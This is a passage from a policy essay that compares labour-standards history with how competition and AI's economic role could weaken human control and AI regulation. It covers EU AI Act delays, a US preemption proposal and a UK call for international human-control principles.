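That power may be the most important difference between the two cases. The workers who campaigned for shorter hours in Massachusetts could strike because the mills needed them. If AI could do workers' jobs, a strike would cost employers much less. Unions would still have their members' votes, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to citizens once they no longer depend on citizens' labour and taxes. Duvenaud goes further and calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration", in Wilbin's summary. Duvenaud thinks it emerged because states needed educated and free citizens to compete with each other. If he is right, competition raised standards while people were useful, and could lower them once they no longer are.

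*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which depend on oil income more than on their citizens' work. The comparison is useful, but the paper describes most people in such countries as living in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi or Omani citizens. Those two countries are better examples of governments that provide for their citizens while giving them little say. That outcome would still count as a loss of control, though a less miserable one.

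Others expect people to keep more power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations. American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand limits on AI. Davidson adds that a gradual loss of control would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

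The labour evidence offers modest support for this side. Florida's voters raised the state minimum wage although neighbouring states had not, and child labour laws protected people who could neither vote nor bargain. In Olney's data, dismissal rules tended to get stricter as union membership fell, so weaker bargaining power did not automatically bring weaker legal protection. But this evidence comes from democracies whose economies still depended on human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear, and labour studies cannot show what would happen without it.

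### Competition over AI rules by late 2026

Competition between governments over AI rules is easier to observe than delegation to AI. But a firm may delegate heavily under strict rules or keep people in charge where no law requires it, so a weaker rule, though it allows more delegation, does not show that firms have delegated more.

The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, which sets requirements, including human oversight, for AI systems in eight high-risk areas. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a new regulation gives companies 16 more months to comply in these areas, until 2 December 2027, while some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The requirements have not changed. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026, as planned.

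Supporters said the changes would reduce burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the result "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has mainly bought itself time. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026), describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The same package also expands restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

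Like Europe's retreat on supply chains, this is closer to regulatory chill than to a race to the bottom. Fear of falling behind helped delay a protection that had not yet applied, and no rival had cut a similar one first. The pattern also fits the finding about cost, because the EU postponed the demanding requirements and kept the cheap one on schedule. But one case is weak evidence, and a delay can have more ordinary causes, such as unfinished technical standards. A second postponement would be more worrying, given that competition from the South helped hold up the next cut in working hours in Massachusetts for 16 years.

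In the United States, politicians have cited competition with China as a reason to prevent regulation. Abiri describes how supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race. The House of Representatives passed the proposal in May 2025, but it did not become law. The proposal was the opposite of the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a national minimum and let states go further. It is also evidence against a race between the states, because Congress would have had little reason to consider a ban if states had already been competing to deregulate.

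Abiri argues that these fears are mistaken, because rivals soon catch up with any lead and clear rules can attract investment. He argues against deregulation but does not measure its effects. AI companies that warn about China have an interest in lighter rules, as mill owners did when they warned about the South. But governments may act on the fear even if it is wrong, just as they may weaken labour standards because they wrongly fear losing investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that countries may face a trade-off between AI progress and safety measures, particularly if they think others are not adopting similar measures.

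Some governments want to move in the other direction. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement that includes human oversight and independent checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI. That order may be sensible, but it resembles Massachusetts unions' decision to wait for the rest of New England before seeking shorter hours at home.

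The labour record suggests that the details of such an agreement would matter more than the principle. Cambodia and several Latin American countries improved enforcement when doing so could gain them better access to the American market. If the British proposal offers no comparable reward, governments might find it easier to write human control into their laws than to ensure that people exercise it.
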